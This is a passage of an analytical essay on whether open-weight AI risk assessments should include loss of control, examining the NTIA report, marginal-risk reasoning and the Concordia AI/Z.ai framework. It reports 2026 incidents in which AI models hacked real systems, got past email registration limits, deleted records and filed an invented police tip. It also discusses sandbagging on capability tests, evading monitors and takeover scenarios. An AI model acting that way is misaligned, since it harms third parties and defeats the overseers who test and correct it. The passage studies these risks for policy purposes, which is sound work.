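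None of the three conditions mentions intent, so loss of control could qualify. Footnote 7's point about extra permissions suggests a difference between open and closed models. Search engines do not evade their operators, and small models are poor at long tasks. Future open models would probably make better agents than those already released. The definition allows assessors to ask how much risk all this adds, but that is a separate and harder question.

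A later chapter defines marginal risk more narrowly. Introducing harm to society, the NTIA writes that its assessment is tied to a framework of marginal risk, "as noted above", and then quotes the sentence from Kapoor and Bommasani that limits marginal risk to "intentional misuse". The definition it gave earlier was broader. The agency does not remark on the change, nor does it keep to the narrower definition, since the same chapter covers models that invent facts or discriminate without anyone intending it. The quotation looks more like careless borrowing than a decision to exclude autonomous harm, but it leaves the report with two official definitions of marginal risk.

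The NTIA also points out a weakness in the evidence for every future risk. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, which provides little evidence about future models. Evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might therefore arrive only after its developer had released it.

### Three policy options and a recommendation

The NTIA compares three courses of action.

| Option | What the government would do | Main arguments for | Main arguments against |
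|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict open weights | Ban or license the release of some models, control exports, or require access to widen in stages | Malicious actors and rival countries would find it harder to adapt advanced models | Outsiders could do less safety research, talent and investment might move abroad, and other countries could still release models |
| Monitor and prepare to respond | Track models and risks, and build up the staff to act on what they find | The public keeps the benefits of openness, and officials gain time and can aim measures at specific risks | Monitoring is expensive, burdens small companies and could expose trade secrets |
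| Accept or promote openness | Leave the matter to industry, or support open models with subsidies and government purchasing | Developers face the least regulation, and research and small businesses benefit | Officials would understand new risks less well, and wider release could make many of them worse |

All the benefits of restriction in this comparison come from keeping models away from people or governments with bad intentions. The comparison omits the possible benefit of keeping a model where its developer can shut it down.

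The agency chose monitoring because it found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were appropriate at the time or that they never would be. It also argued that a ban would make the missing evidence harder to collect, because researchers and officials learn about the technology from open models.

Monitoring would take three steps. First, the government would collect evidence through audits, research and a list of risks to watch. It would then compare that evidence with thresholds set in advance. Finally, if a model's marginal risks substantially outweighed its benefits, the government could restrict access to the weights or take other measures, such as controlling dangerous materials. The NTIA acknowledged that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

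In FedScoop's *Commerce report recommends government monitor open AI foundation model risks*, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the NTIA report as a roadmap for American leadership "by embracing openness". Davidson stressed that it also called for more active monitoring, but neither official mentioned human control in these statements.

### How autonomy could return through monitoring

The monitoring plan is more open to autonomous AI risk than the chapters are. It says the government should keep at least one indicator for each risk it identifies, with a threshold and a set of possible responses. One of the NTIA's examples of a technical indicator is "the ability of AI agents to manipulate the external environment". The agency had used the absence of this ability to justify footnote 7. If agents became good at acting in the world, the indicator would cross its threshold and the agency's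 reason for not discussing the risk would no longer hold.

The NTIA says its list of risks, which it calls a portfolio, should also include "unlikely risks", so officials can start watching for a risk before it is probable or has caused harm. Loss of control fits this description well, but so do many other possibilities. Under the plan, whoever draws up the portfolio chooses among them.

Some of the methods the NTIA recommends for uncertain problems would also suit loss of control, and none of these requires an estimate of probability. They include mapping out possible futures and writing plans that specify in advance when officials will reconsider.

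Monitoring depends on advance warning, which is possible because leading closed models usually gain an ability before open ones do. The NTIA calls this gap the "policymaking runway", when officials can observe an ability in a closed model and decide whether to let it spread. The agency therefore wants audits of closed models in particular, and it expected the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, to examine leading models before and after release.

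Commenters disagreed about how long open models would take to catch up with leading closed ones. The Center for AI Policy put the lag at about a year and a half, and Unlearn.AI at six months to a year. Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, argued that the lag was shrinking, because an open model had taken about 28 months to approach GPT-2 but only about eight to rival GPT-3.5. Meta thought that no general estimate was possible. Caleb Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, expected the lag to grow, since rising costs and greater secrecy could make open models fall further behind. For agents, at least, the lag had become short by June 2026, when Axios reported that the open model GLM-5.2 matched leading closed models at agent work.

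Testing closed models before open models catch up predicts some of the open models' dangers better than others. If a closed model can find flaws in software, an open model with the same skill will probably be about as useful to a hacker. But the harm an agent causes also depends on the model's tendencies and its permissions, and both can differ between open and closed models. Tests of closed models could therefore make open agents look safer than they are.

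The NTIA lists ten factors that could help officials decide which models to watch, including a model's size, training data, test performance, number of users, and ability to do things nobody trained it to do. The list covers what models can do and how widely they spread, but not their own tendencies. The agency says the list is incomplete, so officials could add those tendencies.

An appendix illustrates how the process might work for one risk, that AI lets more people build a weapon and so makes a "domestic malicious actor" more likely to build one. Officials would track how much training a person needs to build the weapon with a model's help, from a doctorate down to no special education, and how easily that person can get the materials, from a heavily regulated supplier to a local shop. A grid matches each combination with possible responses. For example, if someone with a relevant master's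 degree could build the weapon with materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials.

A similar grid could be made for autonomous agents. One indicator could be how long an agent can work on an open-ended task without help, and the other could be the access that operators commonly give it, from reading files to renting computers and spending money. The responses could include limits on releasing certain models and identity checks by cloud companies, which would serve the same purpose as controls on materials in the weapons example. The thresholds would be harder to set because chemists and biologists know roughly what a weapon requires, while no one has comparable knowledge of what an AI system would need to escape control.

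The agency's advice on research also leaves a little room for work on autonomous AI risk. The agency recommends studies of weapons, cybersecurity and "risks of human deception", which follow the sequence of the executive order's three examples. The third example includes both deception and the evasion of human control, but the advice mentions only deception.

### The monitoring after January 2025

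On 20 January 2025, about six months after the NTIA published its report, a new executive order rescinded Order 14110, the report's legal basis, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The rescission also revoked the definition that had brought the evasion of human control within the NTIA's remit.

The monitoring plan was never binding, so the revocation did not formally cancel it. The plan was advice to the president, mostly addressed to "the federal government" as a whole, and it required staff and expertise that the government did not have. Six months was little time to build them. It is unclear whether any agency ever drew up the portfolio of risks or tracked the abilities of agents, as the NTIA had suggested. The revocation did not necessarily prevent this work, since agencies can study AI models under other powers.

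Executive Order 14409 revived part of the idea in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of its tasks resemble those in Order 14110. The new order creates a category of "covered frontier models" and expands the government's voluntary oversight of them on national security grounds, but it does not require developers to get a license or seek clearance before a release.

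## Setting a risk aside as speculative

Kapoor and Bommasani set AI takeover aside as "speculative" in a footnote, and the NTIA used the same word for the evasion of human control. Both treated the label as a reason not to analyze the risk further. Whether that is a good reason depends on what "speculative" means, and people use the word to make at least three different claims.

### What "speculative" can mean

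Sometimes "speculative" means that the harm has never happened. A nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states is speculative in this sense, but the weapons exist and governments have planned for such a war for decades.

People also call a harm speculative when existing systems aren't capable of it. Thirty years ago, people could have explained how a criminal might phone a bank in a customer's cloned voice, but the software was far from good enough. This judgement goes out of date as systems improve, so someone has to keep checking it.

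The most serious charge is that nobody can explain how the harm would happen. If an account jumps from "the AI becomes very clever" to "humanity loses control", an assessor can't tell which abilities to test or which defences to inspect. More data won't help much until someone spells out the steps in between.

Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, under which the true level of a speculative risk may be zero, is closest to this last charge but milder. A critic who uses it accepts that someone has described the steps but doubts that all of them are real. The natural response is to research the doubtful step.

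In its footnote, the NTIA calls the evasion of control "as-yet" speculative because agents were too weak in 2024. It does not dispute that stronger agents could escape. In its chapter on uncertainty, however, the agency uses "speculative" to mean that something has not happened, contrasting risks that are "yet speculative or unforeseen" with harms that are already occurring.

It is harder to tell why Kapoor and Bommasani set the risk aside, because they give no reason. They write of takeover "scenarios", so they knew that people had described how a takeover might go. Their framework begins with a description of how the harm would unfold, and they marked down studies that skipped steps, which suggests they found the takeover descriptions too sketchy. But they also gave weight to the lack of known cases when they judged software flaws, and they may have done the same here.

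### Weapons as a test of consistency

The NTIA's chapters cover the risk from weapons of mass destruction, even though the agency found that models added nothing to it. The NTIA writes that no model available in 2024, open or closed, offered "uplift", or extra help to a person, on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons tasks compared with what was already on the internet. Weak capabilities alone were therefore not enough to keep a risk out of the chapters.

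The discussion nevertheless spans three pages, and much of it is about models that did not exist yet. The NTIA expects that future models could pose a risk if developers train them on confidential data about weapons, or if they become much better at reasoning through many steps. It also discusses biological design tools, AI systems that help scientists design proteins or organisms. Tools large enough to meet the executive order's definition were "just now beginning to appear", but the agency included them because of their potential. The agency then lists questions for further research, such as how much easier it would be to adapt an open model for weapons work than to jailbreak a future closed one.

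The NTIA could have treated future agents the same way. A reader who commented on the report soon after its release noticed the mismatch and thought "as-yet speculative" also fairly described the weapons risk.

| | Weapons made with a model's help | AI systems that evade human control |
|---|---|---|
| Had it happened by 2024? | The NTIA gives no case | The NTIA gives no case |
| Could models of the time do it? | No, they offered nothing beyond the internet | No, agents failed at complex tasks |
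| Could anyone explain how it would happen? | Yes, in steps that chemists and biologists can check | In outline, with open questions about what a model would want |
| What the NTIA gave it | Parts of three pages, plus a worked example of monitoring | A footnote and a few passing remarks |

One reason to treat weapons risk and loss of control differently is that people who might build weapons are known to exist. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve gas, in the Tokyo subway in 1995. An analyst of weapons risk can assume that somebody will want to do harm and concentrate on whether a model would help. With loss of control, the analyst first has to show that a model would act against its operators, and in 2024 there was little evidence on that.

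However, the precedents are weaker support than they look. Aum Shinrikyo made its sarin without a language model. Its attack shows that terrorists sometimes use chemical weapons, which nobody disputes, but it doesn't show whether AI makes such attacks more likely, which was the question the NTIA was considering.

Weapons risk is also easier to measure than the risk of an AI system escaping, which nobody could break down as clearly in 2024. This is why the NTIA could draw up its grid of knowledge and materials. The agency notes that the hardest step may be producing the pathogen or chemical rather than designing the weapon.

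This is the best of the replies, and it would justify a shorter and less confident discussion of loss of control. But it doesn't justify leaving the subject out of the chapters, since the agency could have said which parts of the problem were measurable.

A more practical reply is that the government already has specialists in weapons. The NTIA says that several agencies monitor AI risks in their own fields and that others should defer to them. There was no comparable body of experts on loss of control, so a telecommunications agency may have felt unqualified to assess it. But the NTIA could count on other agencies to keep thinking about chemical weapons whatever it wrote, while its report was one of the few places where the government might have started thinking about loss of control.

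### The case for demanding evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor give the strongest defence of the rule in *AI as Normal Technology*. The essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They worry about policy made in fear of something that may never exist. As the critic oliviahelens summarises their argument in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, drastic measures that assume superintelligent AI will be hard to control will make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather governments work on reducing the uncertainty and on resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it.

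The argument is strong when applied to open weights. A ban on releasing powerful models would certainly sacrifice some benefits, such as outside safety research, to protect against a danger that might not exist. The NTIA reasons similarly when it writes that limits on access "should require significant evidence of risk" because they would burden everyone who uses open models. Without some requirement of this kind, anyone could block any release by imagining a bad enough outcome.

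In his slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which credit its argument to joint work with Kapoor, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of an AI method from the products people build with it and the slow spread of those products. He sees a "big gap between models and products" and warns that tests of a model don't show whether a product will be useful. The same caution applies to tests for danger, because a model that deceives its testers may do no damage in a product that doesn't let it act on anything important.

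All of this supports requiring strong justification for restricting models. It gives much less support to leaving a risk out of an assessment, because an assessment doesn't restrict anyone. Reducing uncertainty about a risk requires studying it, and listing the open questions in an official report is an easy way to begin. On this point, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay conflicts with the 2024 footnotes.

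Researchers can also study a risk before AI systems are capable of causing the harm. In a pilot report on its summer 2025 models, Anthropic examined what it calls sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It left out cases in which people who intend harm play a central role, so its scope is roughly the reverse of Kapoor and Bommasani's. Anthropic concluded that the risk from those models was not significant. Readers may doubt this conclusion because a company has an interest in clearing its own products. But Anthropic argued at length about a risk that the NTIA had felt unable to discuss a year earlier, and other people can check its reasons and revise its conclusion.

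### When the evidence arrives too late

The strongest objection to the rule is the NTIA's own warning that the evidence for restricting a model may arrive only after its release. Nobody can recall published weights, so a government that insists on proof could get it too late to use it.

A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose a developer could delay a release by six months for further study, at a cost of B in lost benefits. Let p be the probability that the model would cause a disaster, C the cost of that disaster, and d the chance that six months of study would uncover the danger in time. Delay is then worthwhile if

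p × d × C > B.

If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a trillion-dollar disaster and a 50% chance that the study would reveal the danger, the left side is $500 million. The developer should wait if the delay costs less than that. This calculation leaves out many factors, including the chance that a rival publishes a similar model in the meantime.

Nobody knows p for loss of control, as a defender of the evidence rule would point out. If it were one in a million, the delay would be worth only $500,000. But an assessor who drops the risk as speculative has in effect set p to zero, which is also an estimate and has no better support. The value of waiting also depends on d. If nobody studies the danger during the delay, d is zero and the delay achieves nothing. Even people who are unsure whether to restrict open models therefore have a reason to want the research.

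Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to harm. Neither mistake is clearly worse in general, but wrongly withholding a model's weights is easier to correct than wrongly publishing them, because the developer can still release them later.

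The NTIA's plan to monitor closed models could provide evidence in time if the danger appears in those models early enough and someone acts on it. Closed models did provide a good deal of evidence in 2026.

### Agents in 2024 and in late 2026

In 2024 the NTIA noted that researchers were still trying to get agents to book flights. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. By the end of 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The NTIA's footnote relied mainly on the claim that agents cannot carry out complex tasks independently, and that claim is no longer true.

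The other reason for treating the risk as speculative was that AI systems had few permissions and resources. That has changed too, sometimes unintentionally. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic announced that some of its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

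In September, Anthropic published a longer investigation, which by then covered four incidents. In each, the company had given a model a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it must break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions wrongly stated that there was no internet access and didn't specify which systems were off limits. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic's products have, and worked for 10 to 34 hours at a stretch.

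The incident that worried Anthropic most involved the model Claude Mythos 5. It set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python programmers get their software, and needed an email address to register. It first looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number so that it could open an email account. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to get into a security company's database.

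Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first largely accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Researchers then reran the model from points midway through the incident, editing what it saw to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model more readily acknowledged that it might do real harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to the model's tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and to its recklessness in pursuing a task.

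Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, because the company had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped when it realised they were real, but in most reruns it kept going.

These conditions were artificial. Anthropic had told the models to hack something, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But a faulty connection doesn't explain every case, because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately allowed internet access when it gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model exceeded the test's limits in nine of 43 runs, and that its actions affected real people and organisations.

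Some of the later cases had little to do with hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes models that used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link shorteners to evade a web tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

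In another of the October cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model sent a homicide tip to a local police department. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, and it left the name and contact fields empty. Filling in a web form takes no advanced ability, so this is one of the smaller harms that the NTIA's argument about weak agents did not cover.

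### What the events of 2026 changed

Autonomous AI has already caused harm. AI systems have broken into companies, deleted records and invented a witness statement without anyone asking them to. A review of *AI as Normal Technology* in Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars review recent work, observes that the paper's argument does not extend to laws about the harms of today's AI. Those harms now include smaller autonomous ones, though the reviewer gave examples such as deepfakes and misinformation.

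Loss of control in the severe sense still has not happened. In the four incidents it investigated, Anthropic found no attempt to escape oversight and no sign that models were working together. The models were also closed and ran on systems where their developer or its partners could end the test. These cases do not show what the same behaviour would lead to in a model anyone can download.

The incidents also show that having no known cases can mean little. One of the four took place in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover it until August, after its first search of about 141,000 records had missed it. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. It could do this because it had kept records of what its models did. The developer of an open-weight model has no such records for the copies that other people run, so a lack of reported incidents is weaker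 evidence that those models are behaving well.

Assessors can no longer claim that AI systems are not capable enough on the grounds that agents can't do long or open-ended tasks. They could still reasonably argue that agents lack some of the abilities that loss of control would require, such as surviving a determined effort to shut them down. But they would need to support that argument with tests of those abilities rather than a general remark about immature technology.

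The evidence on how the harm would come about is mixed. Researchers have been trying to make the steps more concrete. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes simulations in which agents altered records, hid changes to code or coached a human to act for them, with the stated aim of giving "otherwise-abstract threat models" something specific to measure. Some of the same steps appear in the real incidents, in which a model meets an obstacle, produces a justification for bypassing it, and acts on systems that belong to someone else.

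Narayanan and Kapoor expected developers to fix AI systems that acted recklessly, and to some extent this has happened. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But Anthropic had not found the problem in its checks before release, and the newer models' rate is not reassuring. The company also can't be sure how well a simulation predicts what the newer models would do on the real internet.

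The scenario in which a model secretly pursues its own long-term goal has the least support. In a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic writes that it does not believe the model has "dangerous coherent goals", though it had seen the model misbehave to finish difficult tasks, and earlier versions had in rare cases tried to hide what they were doing. An assessor can still fairly call this scenario speculative, in the sense that a crucial step may not be real. Other routes to losing control don't depend on that step, as in the earlier example of the self-copying agent, which was only trying to complete its assigned task.

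## Whether open release adds to loss-of-control risk

An assessor can take loss of control seriously but exclude it from a study of open weights because they think open release does not add to the risk. Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and the model developer Z.ai gave this reason in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* in November 2026.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

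The framework is advice for developers who publish the weights of models near the current frontier. It adapts a general framework that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Lab. The general framework often assumes that a developer can restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a model. Concordia AI and Z.ai checked where that assumption fails in six stages of risk management, from identifying risks to governing them. Z.ai publishes open-weight models, so it has practical experience and a commercial stake in the advice.

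Much of the advice is strict. Developers should test the most dangerous version of a model that a skilled team could make from its weights, and should suspend a release if the model crosses a "red line", a limit that marks an unacceptable outcome.

In the part on identifying risks, Concordia AI and Z.ai cover misuse and accidents but leave out loss of control because they see "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. This is more careful than the footnotes of 2024 because they give a reason that others can test and state what would overturn it.

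Other parts of the framework fit poorly with the exclusion. Some of the red lines that Concordia AI and Z.ai adopt are for loss of control, so a risk missing from their list can still stop a release. That alone is defensible, since a red line could mark a model as too dangerous whether open or closed. But they also write that the safety margin around these lines must be different for open-weight models, because most of a developer's protections disappear once the weights are public. If the same ability to evade control requires more caution in an open model, then open release makes that ability more dangerous.

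They also name "model misalignment" as a threat source, next to malicious users and human error, and write that open-weight models widen the set of threats in each category. Yet when they ask who could realistically use such a model, they describe four types of actor:

- ordinary users, who run the model as they find it or with published jailbreaks;
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune it on a single machine;
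- professional teams, who can retrain it fully and build agents around it;
- well-resourced actors, whose money and computers match those of a developer.

All four types on the list are human, and Concordia AI and Z.ai ask only what each could do with the model. The list would still be useful for assessing autonomous risk if they also asked what each type might do carelessly, such as an ordinary user giving an agent a credit card.

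One accident on their list comes close to loss of control anyway. They warn that a flaw in a popular open model can spread to the many products built on it, and one of their examples is an ability to game monitoring after deployment. Loss of control would require this ability, among others.

### What the subtraction removes

The exclusion rests on marginal risk, which is a subtraction:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without the release

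Let C be the danger from closed models, which exists either way, and let A be whatever the release adds. Then

(C + A) − C = A.

Marginal risk excludes the risk that closed models already create, however large it is. If, hypothetically, closed models create a 10% chance of losing control over the next decade, and publishing one more model leaves that chance at 10%, the marginal risk is zero even though everyone still faces a 10% chance of catastrophe. Marginal risk is what matters to someone deciding whether to publish that model, but it is a terrible measure of whether AI is safe.

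The subtraction justifies leaving out a danger only if A is close to zero, and a large C does not show that it is. For example, evidence that closed models also break into other people's computers shows that C is above zero but gives no information about A.

Simply adding the probabilities is also slightly wrong for a disaster that can happen only once. If closed models cause it with probability c, and the new open model would independently cause it with probability a, the release adds a × (1 − c). If a is 1%, the release adds 0.95 percentage points when c is 5%, but only 0.5 points when c is 50%. The same release looks safer in a more dangerous world because the disaster would more often have happened without it, which is an odd reason to feel reassured.

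It is hard to estimate how much risk an open release adds because that depends on what would happen without it. A company that cannot download a model might use a closed agent for the same job, in which case only the difference in risk between the two agents counts. If the company would otherwise have used no agent, the open agent's entire risk counts. Closed weights could also be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Some of the danger from uncontrolled copies therefore exists even if no weights are published.

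### How publishing weights could raise the risk

Publishing a model's weights can affect the abilities, propensity and opportunity required for loss of control. It also affects how people can respond once something has gone wrong.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor the copies other people run, which matters for autonomous harm as well as for crime. Someone else might notice trouble, because the company running an open agent and its cloud provider may each keep records. Estimates of how often they would notice, and of how much further an unmonitored agent would get, rest on argument rather than measurement.

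The developer also cannot recall an openly released model. A commenter on *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a 2025 essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, described a scenario in which a model performs below its real ability in the developer's internal tests, the developer publishes it in the belief that it is harmless, and it then spreads on its own. There is laboratory evidence for the first step. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. The remaining steps are conjecture. A developer could make the same mistake with a closed model, but would have a chance to correct it while it controlled the servers.

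Open release also multiplies the number of organisations whose precautions have to work. Suppose that 10,000 organisations run agents on the same open model and that each has a one-in-100,000 chance per year of letting an agent get out of hand. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one such event in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%.

These numbers are invented, and the formula exaggerates the contrast with closed models, which also have thousands of business customers. But the provider of a closed model can correct a fault for all its customers at once. Bengio and colleagues mention an ability to get around monitoring among the flaws that companies can inherit from an open model. This is the only link to loss of control in their chapter on open weights.

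The argument about permissions is plausible, but little data supports it. According to Bengio and colleagues, the danger from a deployment depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. They add that competition may push companies to relax limits on access and permissions. The NTIA had already conceded in 2024 that people can give open models more permissions than the developer intended. But customers of closed models also grant broad permissions, and neither source compares them with users of open models. A survey of companies that run agents could resolve much of this uncertainty.

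Open release does change access to the weights. Whoever runs an open model has them, and an agent on the same machine may be able to copy them. The agent would still need somewhere to run the copy. In tests cited by Bengio and colleagues, models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. Those tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and Claude Mythos 5 has since got around a registration requirement by using a disposable email address.

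The best experimental evidence concerns further training. Concordia AI and Z.ai cite work by Qi and colleagues (2023) showing that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can weaken a model's safety training, even if the user doesn't intend it. *Beyond the binary*, a report by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, adds that standard tests often miss the damage. CFG calls the result "unintended misuse", an awkward term because "misuse" usually implies intent.

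Qi and colleagues measured whether models would still refuse harmful requests, and a model that has stopped refusing isn't necessarily inclined to evade its operators. Casper and colleagues point out that fine-tuning services for closed models can cause the same damage, so part of the effect isn't specific to open release. Open release still adds a risk because many people often modify an open model in turn, and any of them can introduce a fault, by accident or as a deliberate backdoor, that the next one doesn't know about.

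### Why the most dangerous systems may be closed

The serious incidents of 2026 described so far all involved closed models. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) describes an agent that escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the internet before it attacked Hugging Face. Open release played no part in this incident. Developers also run their most capable models internally before release and increasingly use them for AI research, which Bengio and colleagues count among the sensitive settings for deploying AI. A model used for this research may be able to access its successor's code.

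If control is lost in a laboratory, open release may not have mattered. That is a good reason to worry about laboratories, but it falls short as an argument about marginal risk, because danger inside laboratories is part of C and cancels out.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that closed models' lead over open ones, which it puts at about six months, could limit loss-of-control risk from open models. If the closed models are aligned, their developers would have six months to discover what is coming, warn people and prepare, and the stronger closed systems could help with defence after that. An open model that tried to take over would then face more capable opponents.

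This argument depends on the closed models being aligned, but according to the same essay, nobody currently knows how to align AI. If the closed models are misaligned, the open model still adds little risk, but only because the closed ones are already a threat. The essay also has no data on how well closed systems would defend against open ones. However, others have measured the lead that the essay estimates.

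### The lead of closed models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and the gap grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true lead could be longer.

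Other measurements mostly give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI found an average of four months since January 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry looked at Z.ai's GLM-5.3, then the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills. The size of the gap also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* reports four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public questions, in which case open models are further behind than headline scores suggest.

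The length of the tasks a model can complete is a closer measure of the abilities that loss of control would require. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated in September that open models trailed closed ones by about 4.4 months on this measure. It also found that the task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. The trends may not continue, since it is usually easier to match existing capabilities than to develop new ones.

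Whether three or six months is enough depends on how quickly people notice danger in a closed model. Anthropic took about seven months to discover a break-in by one of its models. By Raschka's measure, an open model of similar ability could already have been public for months.

A short gap also makes comparisons of ability misleading. Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend the most intensive tests for open models that surpass the closed frontier, and lighter measures for models well below it. This makes some sense for misuse, because a criminal who cannot get the open model may use a better closed one. It works less well for autonomous harm, because a closed model with the same abilities can add much less risk. Its developer can watch it and switch it off, whereas an open release could put thousands of uncontrolled copies into the world.

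### Outside research on open weights

Open release could even lower the risk. Greenblatt, who put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, argues in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* that public weights help safety researchers outside the AI companies. These researchers can retrain a model as they like, study a version that doesn't refuse requests, and examine the model's internal workings. He also expects open models to make the public more aware of what AI can do.

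He guessed that publishing models that could help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. Even so, he thought the reduction in later risks, above all takeover, probably outweighed those deaths. He did not campaign for release, because the benefit seemed less clear than the deaths, which seemed fairly clear.

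A rough calculation shows that this judgement is sensitive to very small changes in the probability of takeover. There are about eight billion people, so if a takeover killed everyone, lowering its probability by one in 80,000 would save as many lives on average as a year of those releases would take. Raising the probability by the same amount would double the expected deaths from release. Nobody can measure a change that small. The sign of A therefore matters more here than its size, and Greenblatt acknowledges that he has not fully justified his view of the sign.

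Readers of the essay disputed how much research depends on large open models. One commenter had looked for safety research that used the weights of DeepSeek's large R1 and V3 models and found little, because researchers were working with much smaller models, such as a version of R1 with eight billion parameters. If that is typical, the world could get most of the research benefit without publishing the most capable models. Someone replied that people did use a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and would probably move to larger ones. Casper and colleagues also credit the release of R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier.

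An assessor who counts only the risk that the next release adds should also count only the added benefit, which is what researchers can learn from that release that they could not have learned from models already public. Greenblatt notes that this benefit would shrink if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models.

He expects open release to become harmful once models can copy themselves and survive on their own, or can speed up progress in AI algorithms to perhaps 1.5 times its current rate. Publishing weights also helps outsiders advance AI, which he considers probably bad. Including loss of control in an assessment may therefore strengthen the case for releasing less capable models, but it may become the main reason to withhold more capable ones.

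### What counts as substantial evidence

Concordia AI and Z.ai are right if "substantial evidence" means a measured increase in loss of control. No such measurement exists or could exist, because severe loss of control has not happened.

Concordia AI and Z.ai use a lower standard of evidence for accidents. They rely on laboratory experiments on fine-tuning, and on the reasoning that flaws in a shared model will spread and that downstream companies may ignore corrections. They do not count real accidents or compare their number between open and closed models. The same experiments and reasoning apply to a model that evades control, although it is also uncertain whether a model would tend to do so at all. This uncertainty would justify a shorter and more tentative entry in the list of risks, but it doesn't show that open release makes no difference.

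The promise to revise the list is also weaker than it looks, because evidence that open release amplifies loss of control would have to come largely from copies that the developer can't observe. Concordia AI and Z.ai themselves describe post-release monitoring of open models as underdeveloped. Experiments could supply some of this evidence sooner. For example, researchers could fine-tune an open model on ordinary business data and check whether it became more likely to bypass restrictions, then repeat the test on a closed model through its fine-tuning service.

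### Three baselines for one release

Even with perfect evidence, the marginal risk of a release would depend on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the state of the world in an earlier year such as 2023, and a company's own previous model.

Loss of control is unusual because nothing like it existed before AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates baseline risk from historical frequencies, but notes that this applies differently to loss-of-control scenarios because they have no baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly distinguishes dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, from new ones, such as "rogue AI", and recommends using marginal risk for the first group.

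The consequences are large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of losing control of AI during some period is 4% with closed models alone, 5% with existing open models included, and 5.5% after one more open release.

| Baseline | Risk in the baseline | Difference after the new release | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A world without modern AI | 0% | 5.5 points | Whether to build such systems at all |
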